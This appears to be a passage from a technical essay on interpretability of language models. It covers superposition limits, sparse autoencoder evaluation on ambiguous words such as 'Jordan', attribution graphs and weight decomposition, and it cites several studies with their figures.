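The size of the stock doesn't appear in this formula. It matters because every absent feature is another chance for a false reading. If a model has 100,000 features and the interference follows a normal distribution, the numbers are roughly as follows:

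| Active features | Typical interference | Absent features that read above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.06 | almost none |
| 32 | 0.09 | almost none |
| 64 | 0.13 | 3 |
| 128 | 0.18 | 230 |
| 256 | 0.25 | 2,300 |

Going from 64 to 256 active features only doubles the interference, but it raises the number of false readings from a handful to many times the number of features present. Tokens with many active properties are therefore hard to represent in superposition, though they aren't evidence of it. Sakata and colleagues found that 20 dimensions can separate 7,877 entities, but that is much less demanding because a name usually refers to only one entity at a time.

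Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved more general versions of this for features that are either on or off and are read with a ReLU and a suitable bias. If features are active at random and their directions are spread evenly enough, the readers recover exactly the set of active features with high probability, as long as the average number of active features is well below d / log n, where n is the total number of features.

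Fewer features can be active at once if the readers must work for every combination, because in some combinations the overlaps all push in the same direction. The limit is then around √d active features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give the exact limit for directions that all overlap by the same amount. If such an arrangement of 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions exists, its readers would be right for any 33 active features but wrong for some set of 34.

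These limits depend on the decoder. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that accurately reads every combination of k features needs an activation width that grows almost as fast as k². An algorithm that searches for a small set of features to explain the activation needs a width that grows only in proportion to k, apart from a logarithmic factor. Neurons and attention heads can't run such a search in one step, so a researcher with a good algorithm might recover properties from the activation at "Jordan" that the model's next layer can't read reliably.

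### Trained features compared with random ones

The figure of 0.125 assumes random directions, equal strengths and a reader whose weights match the direction of the feature it reads. Real strengths vary, so k/d becomes the sum of the squared strengths divided by d. One feature with a strength of 5 then causes as much interference as 25 features with a strength of 1.

Spreading the directions more evenly hardly helps. From a lower bound on overlap that Shi and colleagues give, the average squared overlap between n directions is at least

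(n − d) / (d(n − 1))

For 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, this is 96% of the value for random directions, so the best possible arrangement would lower the typical interference only from 0.125 to about 0.122. Training can do better by keeping features apart if they often occur together and letting them overlap if they rarely do.

Overlap can even be useful. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage of Wikipedia text. With 200 dimensions, related words formed clusters. If all interference were harmful, the network should have kept them apart. "December" and "Christmas" overlapped, so the presence of "December" raised the reading for "Christmas". This usually helped, because passages that mention one often mention the other.

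The clusters weakened when the network had 800 dimensions, but returned when training also penalised large weights. The researchers explain that giving every feature a full-strength direction requires a total squared weight of about n, the number of features. Using the correlations between words to reconstruct them from a smaller set of patterns requires only about d. Prieto and colleagues suggest that the same effect helps explain why related features cluster in language models, which developers also often train with a penalty on large weights.

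For "Jordan", the "country" direction might overlap with "Middle East". This would reinforce the right reading for the kingdom, but it would also raise "Middle East" slightly for a country in South America. The reading would then depend partly on which properties usually occur together. Prieto and colleagues note that interference matches the signal less well on inputs whose correlations differ from those in the training data.

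*Spectral Superposition* (2026) calls this kind of overlap structural interference and distinguishes it from incidental interference. In its example, the features for the objects in a hand game interfere with one another, and so do the features for a coin, but the two groups do not interfere with each other.

The properties of one token are often related, so structural overlap could make the interference much larger than the random calculation predicts. Random overlaps partly cancel, so their total grows with √k, but the total grows with k when the overlaps all have the same sign. If 64 active features each overlapped with an absent one by 0.05 in the same direction, the absent feature would read as 64 × 0.05 = 3.2, more than three times as strong as a feature that was present.

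### Overlap caused by shared spelling

Measurements of overlap in real models have another problem, which is that some of the overlap comes from shared spelling. To separate this effect from compression, Ait Hou and Hwa used pairs of sentences of four kinds:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" as a lender, twice | "bank" as a lender and as a riverside |
| Different word | a word and its synonym | two unrelated words |

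The sentences came from SemCor, a collection in which human annotators marked the meaning of each word. Each of the 407 target words had two clearly different meanings.

To compare the effect of sharing a word with that of sharing a meaning, the researchers calculated a lexical ratio:

ratio = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning)

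Each term is the average similarity for one kind of pair. A positive ratio means sharing a word produces more overlap than sharing a meaning. In GPT-2, the ratio was 0.74 in the first layer and 0.29 in the last, with most of the fall in the first five layers. In a repeat with 20 nouns from Wikipedia, it fell from 0.98 to 0.57, so the size of the ratio depends a lot on the choice of words.

One would expect this kind of fall if the model starts from the word's embedding row and gradually adds meaning from the context. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the effect is more than a leftover from the embedding table, because the ratio is slightly higher in GPT-2's first layer (0.735) than in the table itself (0.713). But the ratio drops to 0.63 in the next layer and never returns to the table's level. The first layer raises the ratio more in LLaMA-2-13B, from 0.82 to 0.91, and does not raise it in BERT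 or ELECTRA.

Word order probably adds to the overlap in most of the nine models. In a left-to-right model such as GPT-2, two meanings of "bank" will look alike if the clue to which one is meant comes later in the sentence. BERT can use words on both sides, and its ratio fell further, to 0.21. ELECTRA can too, but its ratio climbed back to 0.54 in the last layer, so missing context doesn't explain all of the overlap.

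Ait Hou and Hwa found the same effect in sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Between 18% and 36% of the SAE features active at these words blended the two senses, meaning they activated with similar strength for both. In GPT-2, an SAE with four times as many features gave nearly the same result.

Blending senses by this measure isn't necessarily a fault. A "proper noun" feature should be equally active for Jordan the country and Jordan the player, and there would be no reason to split it in a larger dictionary. One feature the researchers highlight was similarly active for both meanings of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and it was active on 47.5% of all inputs. They conclude that it encodes word form. But a feature active on nearly half of all inputs can't identify any one of those words, so it more likely tracks some general property they share.

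There is good support for the study's narrower claim that a neuron responding to both meanings of "bank" is only weak evidence that the model has compressed two concepts into it. Ait Hou and Hwa accept that such neurons probably have a use. Spelling is a real feature, and the token heads in Llama-2-7b depend on such information to copy words exactly.

This doesn't mean the model has less superposition overall. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary but only 3,072 neurons in each MLP block. If those neurons represent the identities of most tokens, the identities have to share neurons. Attributing an overlap to spelling changes which features we think share neurons, but the number of such features may be about the same.

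The researchers' own correction for spelling was also fairly small. It reclassified 6.5% of the neurons flagged as polysemantic in one middle layer of GPT-2, and 10.4% on average across layers. They call these figures conservative lower bounds. About 57% of the input pairs that activated flagged neurons shared a word, but the researchers caution that this isn't a general rate because the test used only ambiguous words.

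They tried to isolate the spelling information by removing 20 directions that separate words from their synonyms. The lexical ratio in GPT-2 fell from 0.65 to 0.41, and removing 50 directions reversed the gap between shared words and shared meanings. But the published figures for this test are inconsistent, because they show similarity rising for shared words and falling for shared meanings, which would widen the gap.

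The causal results are weaker in larger models. In models with up to 345 million parameters, replacing the activity of sense-distinguishing neurons with its average changed the output distribution 3 to 5 times as much as doing the same to sense-blind or random neurons. At 12 to 13 billion parameters, the ratio was 1.2 to 2.1. The researchers didn't run this test on the 70-billion-parameter model.

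Even in GPT-2, some of the effects were no larger than those of random removals. On sentences with one sense, removing the neurons for that sense raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.55, while removing random neurons lowered it by 0.64. Removing the neurons for the other sense had a clearer effect, raising perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by 0.10 on the others.

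A practical test used ROME, a method that edits a model's weights to change a fact, to try to change a prediction for one meaning of a word without affecting predictions for the other. Restricting the edit to neurons that distinguish the two meanings raised the selectivity score from 0.519 to 0.540. The gain was statistically significant (p = 0.002) but too small to suggest that neurons tracking word form cause most of the unwanted changes.

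The study did not test names. Its 407 words were 156 common nouns and 251 verbs, and shared spelling had a larger effect for nouns. Two people called Michael Jordan share more than a spelling, since both are people and both names are proper nouns. A similar study of names would therefore have to compare namesakes with people who have different names, to avoid counting the similarity between any two people as an effect of spelling. In place of synonyms, it could use different names for the same thing, such as "Holland" and "the Netherlands".

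## How should the features found at an ambiguous token be interpreted?

Suppose that a text opens with "Jordan" and a researcher runs a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the activation x there. The result has the form

x ≈ constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is a learned direction and each f is its strength. An invented result might include these five features, with the last two columns added for one later reader, whose weights r pick up "country":

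| Label | Strength f | Overlap r · d | Contribution to reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| proper noun | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| basketball player | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle Eastern place | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| begins with J | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| kingdom | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |

The first two columns are what an SAE supplies. They establish that the activation is close to a certain sum of directions, and that each direction tends to be active on texts that fit its label. They don't show what any reader receives. Leaving out the constant, that is

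r · x = f₁(r · d₁) + f₂(r · d₂) + … + r · error

where the error is the part of the activation that the SAE failed to rebuild. The strongest feature in the table contributes nothing to this reader. The reader gets 0.6 for "country", although no feature has that label. A researcher who deleted only "kingdom" would lower the reading to 0.4, and might wrongly conclude that the country hardly matters.

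Training encourages this kind of splitting. An SAE is trained to minimise its squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the feature strengths. Suppose that "country" and "Middle East" are at right angles and often occur together, each with a strength of 1. If the SAE uses both directions, the strengths sum to 2. A single direction halfway between them rebuilds the same vector with a strength of 1.41, so the penalty is smaller. A dictionary with spare capacity will tend to add such combined directions, and the general "country" feature may then be inactive at "Jordan".

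### Labels from the strongest examples

A label based on the examples that activate a feature most strongly may cover only part of what the feature responds to. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* tests whether one label is enough. For each neuron or SAE feature, the method collects 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of activations, sorts them into five clusters by meaning, and has a language model describe each cluster. Earlier work had labelled one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM found that it responds to several distinct concepts.

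To score a description, the researchers generated new texts that fit it and checked whether the feature was more active on them than on random texts. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five descriptions scored 0.85, while an earlier method that gives one description scored 0.64. But picking the best of five gives PRISM an advantage, and its average description scored only 0.65. For SAE features in Gemma, even the best of five scored 0.54, below the 0.62 of existing single labels. Multiple descriptions seem useful for neurons, but there is little evidence that they improve on ordinary labels for SAE features.

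A label also describes when a feature is active, which can differ from how the feature affects the output. To find out what the "basketball player" feature does at "Jordan", a researcher has to look at the components that read it.

### Testing SAEs on words with two meanings

In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE features separate the meanings of ambiguous words. They used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half, as with "space" in "walked in outer space" and "the space between his teeth". Each shared word was a single token in GPT-2 small. For each sentence, they recorded which SAE feature was strongest at that word.

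The strongest feature should be the same when the meaning is the same, and different when it is different. They counted "same feature" as a positive result and used these measures:

- Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs that have the same top feature.
- Precision is the share of pairs with the same top feature that have the same meaning.
- F1 combines precision and recall: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).
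- Specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs that have different top features.

Developers usually judge SAEs by how accurately they rebuild activations with a given number of active features. Two newer designs, TopK and JumpReLU, do better on that test than the original ReLU design. But Minegishi and colleagues found that ReLU had the highest F1, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK. So an SAE can rebuild activations more efficiently without separating meanings better. Larger dictionaries improved accuracy until they reached about 64 times the width of the activation.

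However, F1 is an imperfect measure of separation. An SAE whose top feature depended only on the word, not its meaning, would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, and so an F1 of 0.67. Specificity has the opposite weakness, because an SAE that activated features at random would almost always pick different ones and score high. The researchers confirmed this with a random SAE and recommend considering all the measures together.

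This matters for their findings about where GPT-2 separates meanings. Specificity rose from about the sixth of the model's 12 layers. In the one layer where they compared components, it was much higher for the attention output than for the MLP output or the residual stream. Both results fit the idea that attention brings in context that later layers use to determine the meaning. But the SAEs also reconstructed deep layers less accurately, and those trained on attention output had lower F1 scores, so less consistent features could explain part of the rise in specificity.

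The researchers also multiplied top features by the output matrix to see which tokens they promoted. For "space", the promoted tokens fit each meaning, with "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity" for outer space and "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated" for a gap. But for "ball" in the sense of a dance, the feature mostly promoted "oons", "istics" and "oon", which turn "ball" into "balloons", "ballistics" and "balloon". The feature distinguishes this "ball" from the one in sport, but "dance" would be a poor label for it.

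Minegishi and colleagues point out that the test uses only the strongest feature, which may have nothing to do with meaning. In the invented list for "Jordan", that feature is "proper noun". It would be strongest for both the country and the player, so this would count as a failure even if weaker features separated the two perfectly. Similarly, Ait Hou and Hwa found features that blend senses, but the whole list may still distinguish those senses.

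### Tracing features to their readers

An attribution graph shows which features affect which later ones on a particular prompt. Researchers first train transcoders, which are similar to SAEs and predict an MLP block's output from its input through a layer of sparse features. The active features become the nodes. The weight of each link is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by how much the later feature would change per unit of that activation.

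Take "Jordan borders Syria, and its capital is". Suppose that a country feature at "Jordan" has a strength of 0.6, and a head at "is" attends to the name with a weight of 0.5. If each unit that arrives at "is" raises a "say Amman" feature by 1.2, the link between the two features is

0.6 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.36

This connects a feature on the list to the part of the model that reads it and shows how much the feature contributes. But the calculation takes the attention weight of 0.5 as given, so the graph doesn't explain why the head attended to "Jordan".

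In *Progress on Attention*, an informal update from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues call this the core remaining problem. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, for example, most of the interesting computation may be in choosing which answer to attend to.

One approach is to break down the attention score in the same way as the activation. Queries and keys are both linear in the activations they come from. If each activation is a sum of features, then, apart from constants and errors, the score is a sum over pairs:

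score = sum over a and b of f_a · f_b · (d_a W_Q) · (d_b W_K) / √(key length)

Here a indexes the features at the token that attends, and b indexes those at the token it attends to. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through such interactions and adds them to attribution graphs. For example, a "capital wanted" feature at "is" might contribute 2.4 to the score through its interaction with a "country" feature at "Jordan", and 0.5 through its interaction with a "proper noun" feature there.

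Those numbers would explain why the head attends to countries, but "Syria" is a country too. If it has the same two features at the same strengths, it also scores 2.9, and softmax gives both names equal weight. Some other information must identify Jordan as the referent of "its". *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* identifies subspaces of queries and keys for both kinds of information: semantic categories and binding (keeping track of which items in a text belong together). Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, likewise search for the low-dimensional features that make a head attend to a token.

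A complete explanation of one head may still miss much of the behaviour. Jermyn and colleagues trained a transcoder with 100,000 features to imitate an attention layer in an 18-layer model, letting each feature move between tokens through any mixture of the layer's heads. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same error. Its features were also harder to interpret because they more often linked tokens with no apparent connection. In another test, one SAE trained on the values of heads in two layers needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs. So "the head that reads the country" may often be a group of heads spread over several layers. Jermyn and colleagues ask readers to treat these results as preliminary.

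### Dividing the activation into subspaces

An SAE lists "country" and "basketball player" in the same way as "country" and "proper noun", although only the first pair conflicts. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) use a method that treats these pairs differently. They assume that features come in groups whose members exclude one another. For instance, the previous token can't be both "the" and another word. Directions within a group can therefore overlap, while directions from different groups should be at right angles.

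This suggests a way to find the groups without labels. Suppose one group has three possible values, another has two, and each value is either fully present or absent. There are then six possible activations. In the subspace for the three-value group, they fall on only three points, so each activation shares its point with another. A subspace that mixes the two groups would spread them over more points. Huang and Hahn therefore rotate the activation space and divide it into subspaces so that, within each subspace, every activation is as close as possible to its nearest neighbour. During training, they merge subspaces that still share a lot of information.

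In GPT-2 small, they examined one occurrence of the token "a" after the fifth layer. They searched about a million recorded activations for those that matched it in a given subspace, then looked for what the matching texts had in common. Four subspaces gave four different answers:

- the current token, "a"
- the token before it, "under"
- its position in the text, around 118
- the topic, which was licences and permission

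This is direct evidence that one activation can hold compatible properties in separate subspaces. The subspaces usually kept the same role in other texts, though some changed roles with the context.

Huang and Hahn also tested the subspaces with interventions on tasks whose mechanisms earlier research had traced. They swapped one subspace at a time and scored how concentrated the effect was, from 0 if it was spread evenly across subspaces to nearly 1 if it came from a single one. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces built by clustering SAE features and 0.21 for random ones. They chose their settings by performance on these same tests, so the comparison probably favors their method somewhat.

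Another experiment separated what the model already knew from what it read in the prompt. Qwen2.5-1.5B read a text claiming that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then completed "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in". On prompts like this, it followed the text about 60% of the time. When the researchers replaced the values in one 256-dimensional subspace with those from a text about a made-up person, whom the model knew nothing about, it followed the text every time. Replacing them with values from a text that disrupted only the earlier claim had no such effect. A different, 64-dimensional subspace mattered mainly for copying that claim. The researchers made these swaps at every token, so the experiment doesn't show that the activation at "Planck" alone contained both kinds of information.

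For "Jordan", this method would ideally find one subspace for spelling, another for grammar and a third for who or what the name refers to. "Country" and "basketball player" would be incompatible values in the third. An unresolved "Jordan" would be a mixture inside that subspace, and would look different from a name with several compatible properties. Nobody has tested this, and the method may be too coarse to show the difference. It started with subspaces of at least 32 dimensions, and Huang and Hahn could not interpret some of the small ones. It also assumes that subspaces are at right angles, which need not be true in a model.

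### Dividing the weights instead

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, break down the weights that read and write activations, instead of the activations themselves. They rewrite each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts, which they call subcomponents. Each one reads a single direction and writes a single direction:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

A subcomponent reads direction V and writes direction U. Training favours a set in which only a few subcomponents are needed at any one token. The model's output should stay nearly the same when the method wholly or partly removes any combination of the others, even one chosen to change the output as much as possible.

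They applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use, and an average of 205 of them mattered at any one token position. Making more subcomponents available didn't increase the number in use. But in transcoders trained on the same model, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. A further check confirmed that the transcoders were splitting features instead of finding new ones.

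The method gives each subcomponent two scores at a token. The activation measures how strongly the subcomponent responds to the residual stream, and the causal importance estimates whether the output would change without it. One subcomponent in the second layer's query weights responds strongly to most linking verbs, such as "is", "seems" and "remains". But it is usually causally important only when the verb follows "it", "there" or "here", as in "there is a problem".

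The difference arises because this subcomponent interacts strongly with two in the key weights, one that responds to "it" and another that responds to "there", "here" and "it". In "there is", the query matches the key at "there", so the head attends to that token. In "she is", the query is just as present but has little to match. Labeling the subcomponent "linking verb" would correctly describe when it activates but would be misleading about how it is used.

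The researchers also built attribution graphs from subcomponents. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. One pathway begins at "princess", where the first MLP block writes information associated with women. Attention in the last layer copies this information to "lost". Deleting one subcomponent from that layer's attention output changed the top prediction to "his". A subcomponent early in this pathway is also active in other contexts, including scientific ones, so its most varied examples would be a poor guide to what it contributes here.

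A graph of six subcomponents gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model. When the researchers partly restored the subcomponents that the graph left out, in the most damaging combination they could find, the probability fell below 0.0005. A graph of 150 subcomponents still gave 0.443 under the same kind of test. The six were sufficient in one artificial setting, but the model also relies on many others, partly to suppress competing predictions.

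The decomposition also has limits. When the search for damaging combinations ran longer, the rebuilt model's predictions stopped resembling the original's. The evidence on whether heads read separate subspaces is also weak, because the overlap between what the second-layer heads that attend to the previous token read was mostly close to chance or slightly lower. The method works on a four-layer model but may not scale to the models in which researchers have studied names.

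### Readable, faithful and used

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) studies how Mistral-7B represents groups of people, and distinguishes whether information is readable, whether its arrangement matches the world, and whether the model uses it. Earlier work had shown that probes can read a group's opinions from a model's activations. Robbani asked whether the groups are also arranged faithfully, meaning that groups with similar opinions in real surveys have similar activations.

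The study covered 169 groups defined by two attributes, such as Democrats aged 18–29. For every pair of groups with the same two kinds of attribute, Robbani measured the distance between their answers in Pew Research Center surveys and the distance between their activations in the model. Fidelity is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. Robbani calculated it at 1,089 places: every attention head, every MLP output and the residual stream at each layer. Choosing the best of so many places would inflate the result, so the reported values, which reached 0.63, come from data not used to choose the place.

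To test use, Robbani first replaced the entire group description in the prompt. On average, the effect on the model's predicted answers was less than 2% of its prediction error, so there was little influence for any internal representation to have. The next test replaced the outputs of all 32 heads in one layer, at the token that names the group, with those for another group. It measured whether the predictions moved towards the other group's real answers. These are the results for layer 11, which Robbani had selected because a head there had high fidelity:

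| Attributes | Fidelity | p-value for causal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.63 | 0.022 |
| Education and income | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Religion and party | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Race and party | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Race and political ideology | 0.30 | 0.002 |
| Race and religion | 0.21 | 0.27 |

After correction for the number of tests, a p-value had to be below about 0.004 to count as significant. The only result that passed was for race and political ideology, which had among the lowest fidelity. The fidelity of an arrangement therefore did not indicate where the model used the information.

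The evidence for a lack of use is weaker than the evidence for fidelity. Each test of use had only 12 pairs of groups, so it could easily miss a small effect. The replacements also changed only one layer at a time, and the model may hold the same information in several layers. Robbani repeated the fidelity measurements on a second family of models but ran the replacements only on Mistral-7B.

Probe accuracy can also be misleading. A probe on one 128-dimensional head predicted survey answers 21–31% more accurately than the model's own answers did. But averaging the other groups' real answers to the same question was even more accurate, and the probe recovered almost none of the differences between groups on individual questions. Most of its accuracy came from information about the question rather than the group. A probe for "country" at "Jordan" needs a similar comparison with a guess based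 on everything except the property the probe is meant to detect.

### A worked interpretation of "Jordan"

The following example is an illustration, and all of its numbers are invented. A model with 32 layers reads two texts:

- "Jordan borders Syria, and its capital is", where it gives "Amman" a probability of 70%
- "Jordan dunked again for his team, the", where it gives "Bulls" a probability of 60%

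The name comes first in both, so its activation is identical in the two texts at every layer. At layer 12, an SAE finds a "country" feature and a "basketball player" feature, among others. The researcher then tests four claims about them:

| Claim | Token, layer and feature | Reader | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The country reading helps to supply the capital | "Jordan", layer 12, "country" | Head A in layer 18, at "is" | Delete the feature from what this head copies | "Amman" falls from 70% to 25% |
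| The player reading helps to supply the team | "Jordan", layer 12, "basketball player" | Head B in layer 20, at the final "the" | Delete the feature from what this head copies | "Bulls" falls from 60% to 20% |
| The player reading isn't needed for the capital | "Jordan", layer 12, "basketball player" | All later components | Delete the feature at the name | "Amman" stays at 70% |
| The question draws attention to the name | "is", layer 17, "capital wanted" | The query of head A | Delete the feature from the query only | Attention to "Jordan" falls from 0.5 to 0.1 |

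As a control, the researcher deletes other features in ways that change each reader's input by the same amount, and the probabilities barely move. The SAE's list alone would have supported only the claim that both readings were present. The deletions support the more specific claim that head A uses the country feature in the first text and head B uses the player feature of the same activation in the second.

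The remaining 25% for "Amman" may come from heads that read the name at other layers, or from a second feature that also carries the country. The researcher can test the second explanation by deleting "Middle Eastern place" and "kingdom" along with "country". The result for the player feature in the first text needs the same check, because a separate "Chicago athlete" feature could have made up for the deletion.

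Deleting the country feature also doesn't show whether it identifies Jordan or only indicates that the name is a country, with other features determining which one. To find out, the researcher can replace the country feature at "Jordan" with the one active at "Egypt" in "Egypt borders Libya, and its capital is". If head A then makes the model answer "Cairo", the feature identifies the country. If the answer is still "Amman", a label such as "name of a country" would be more accurate than "Jordan the country". As with the attributes of cities, the researcher would also have to check whether the swap changed the model's answers about the name's spelling.
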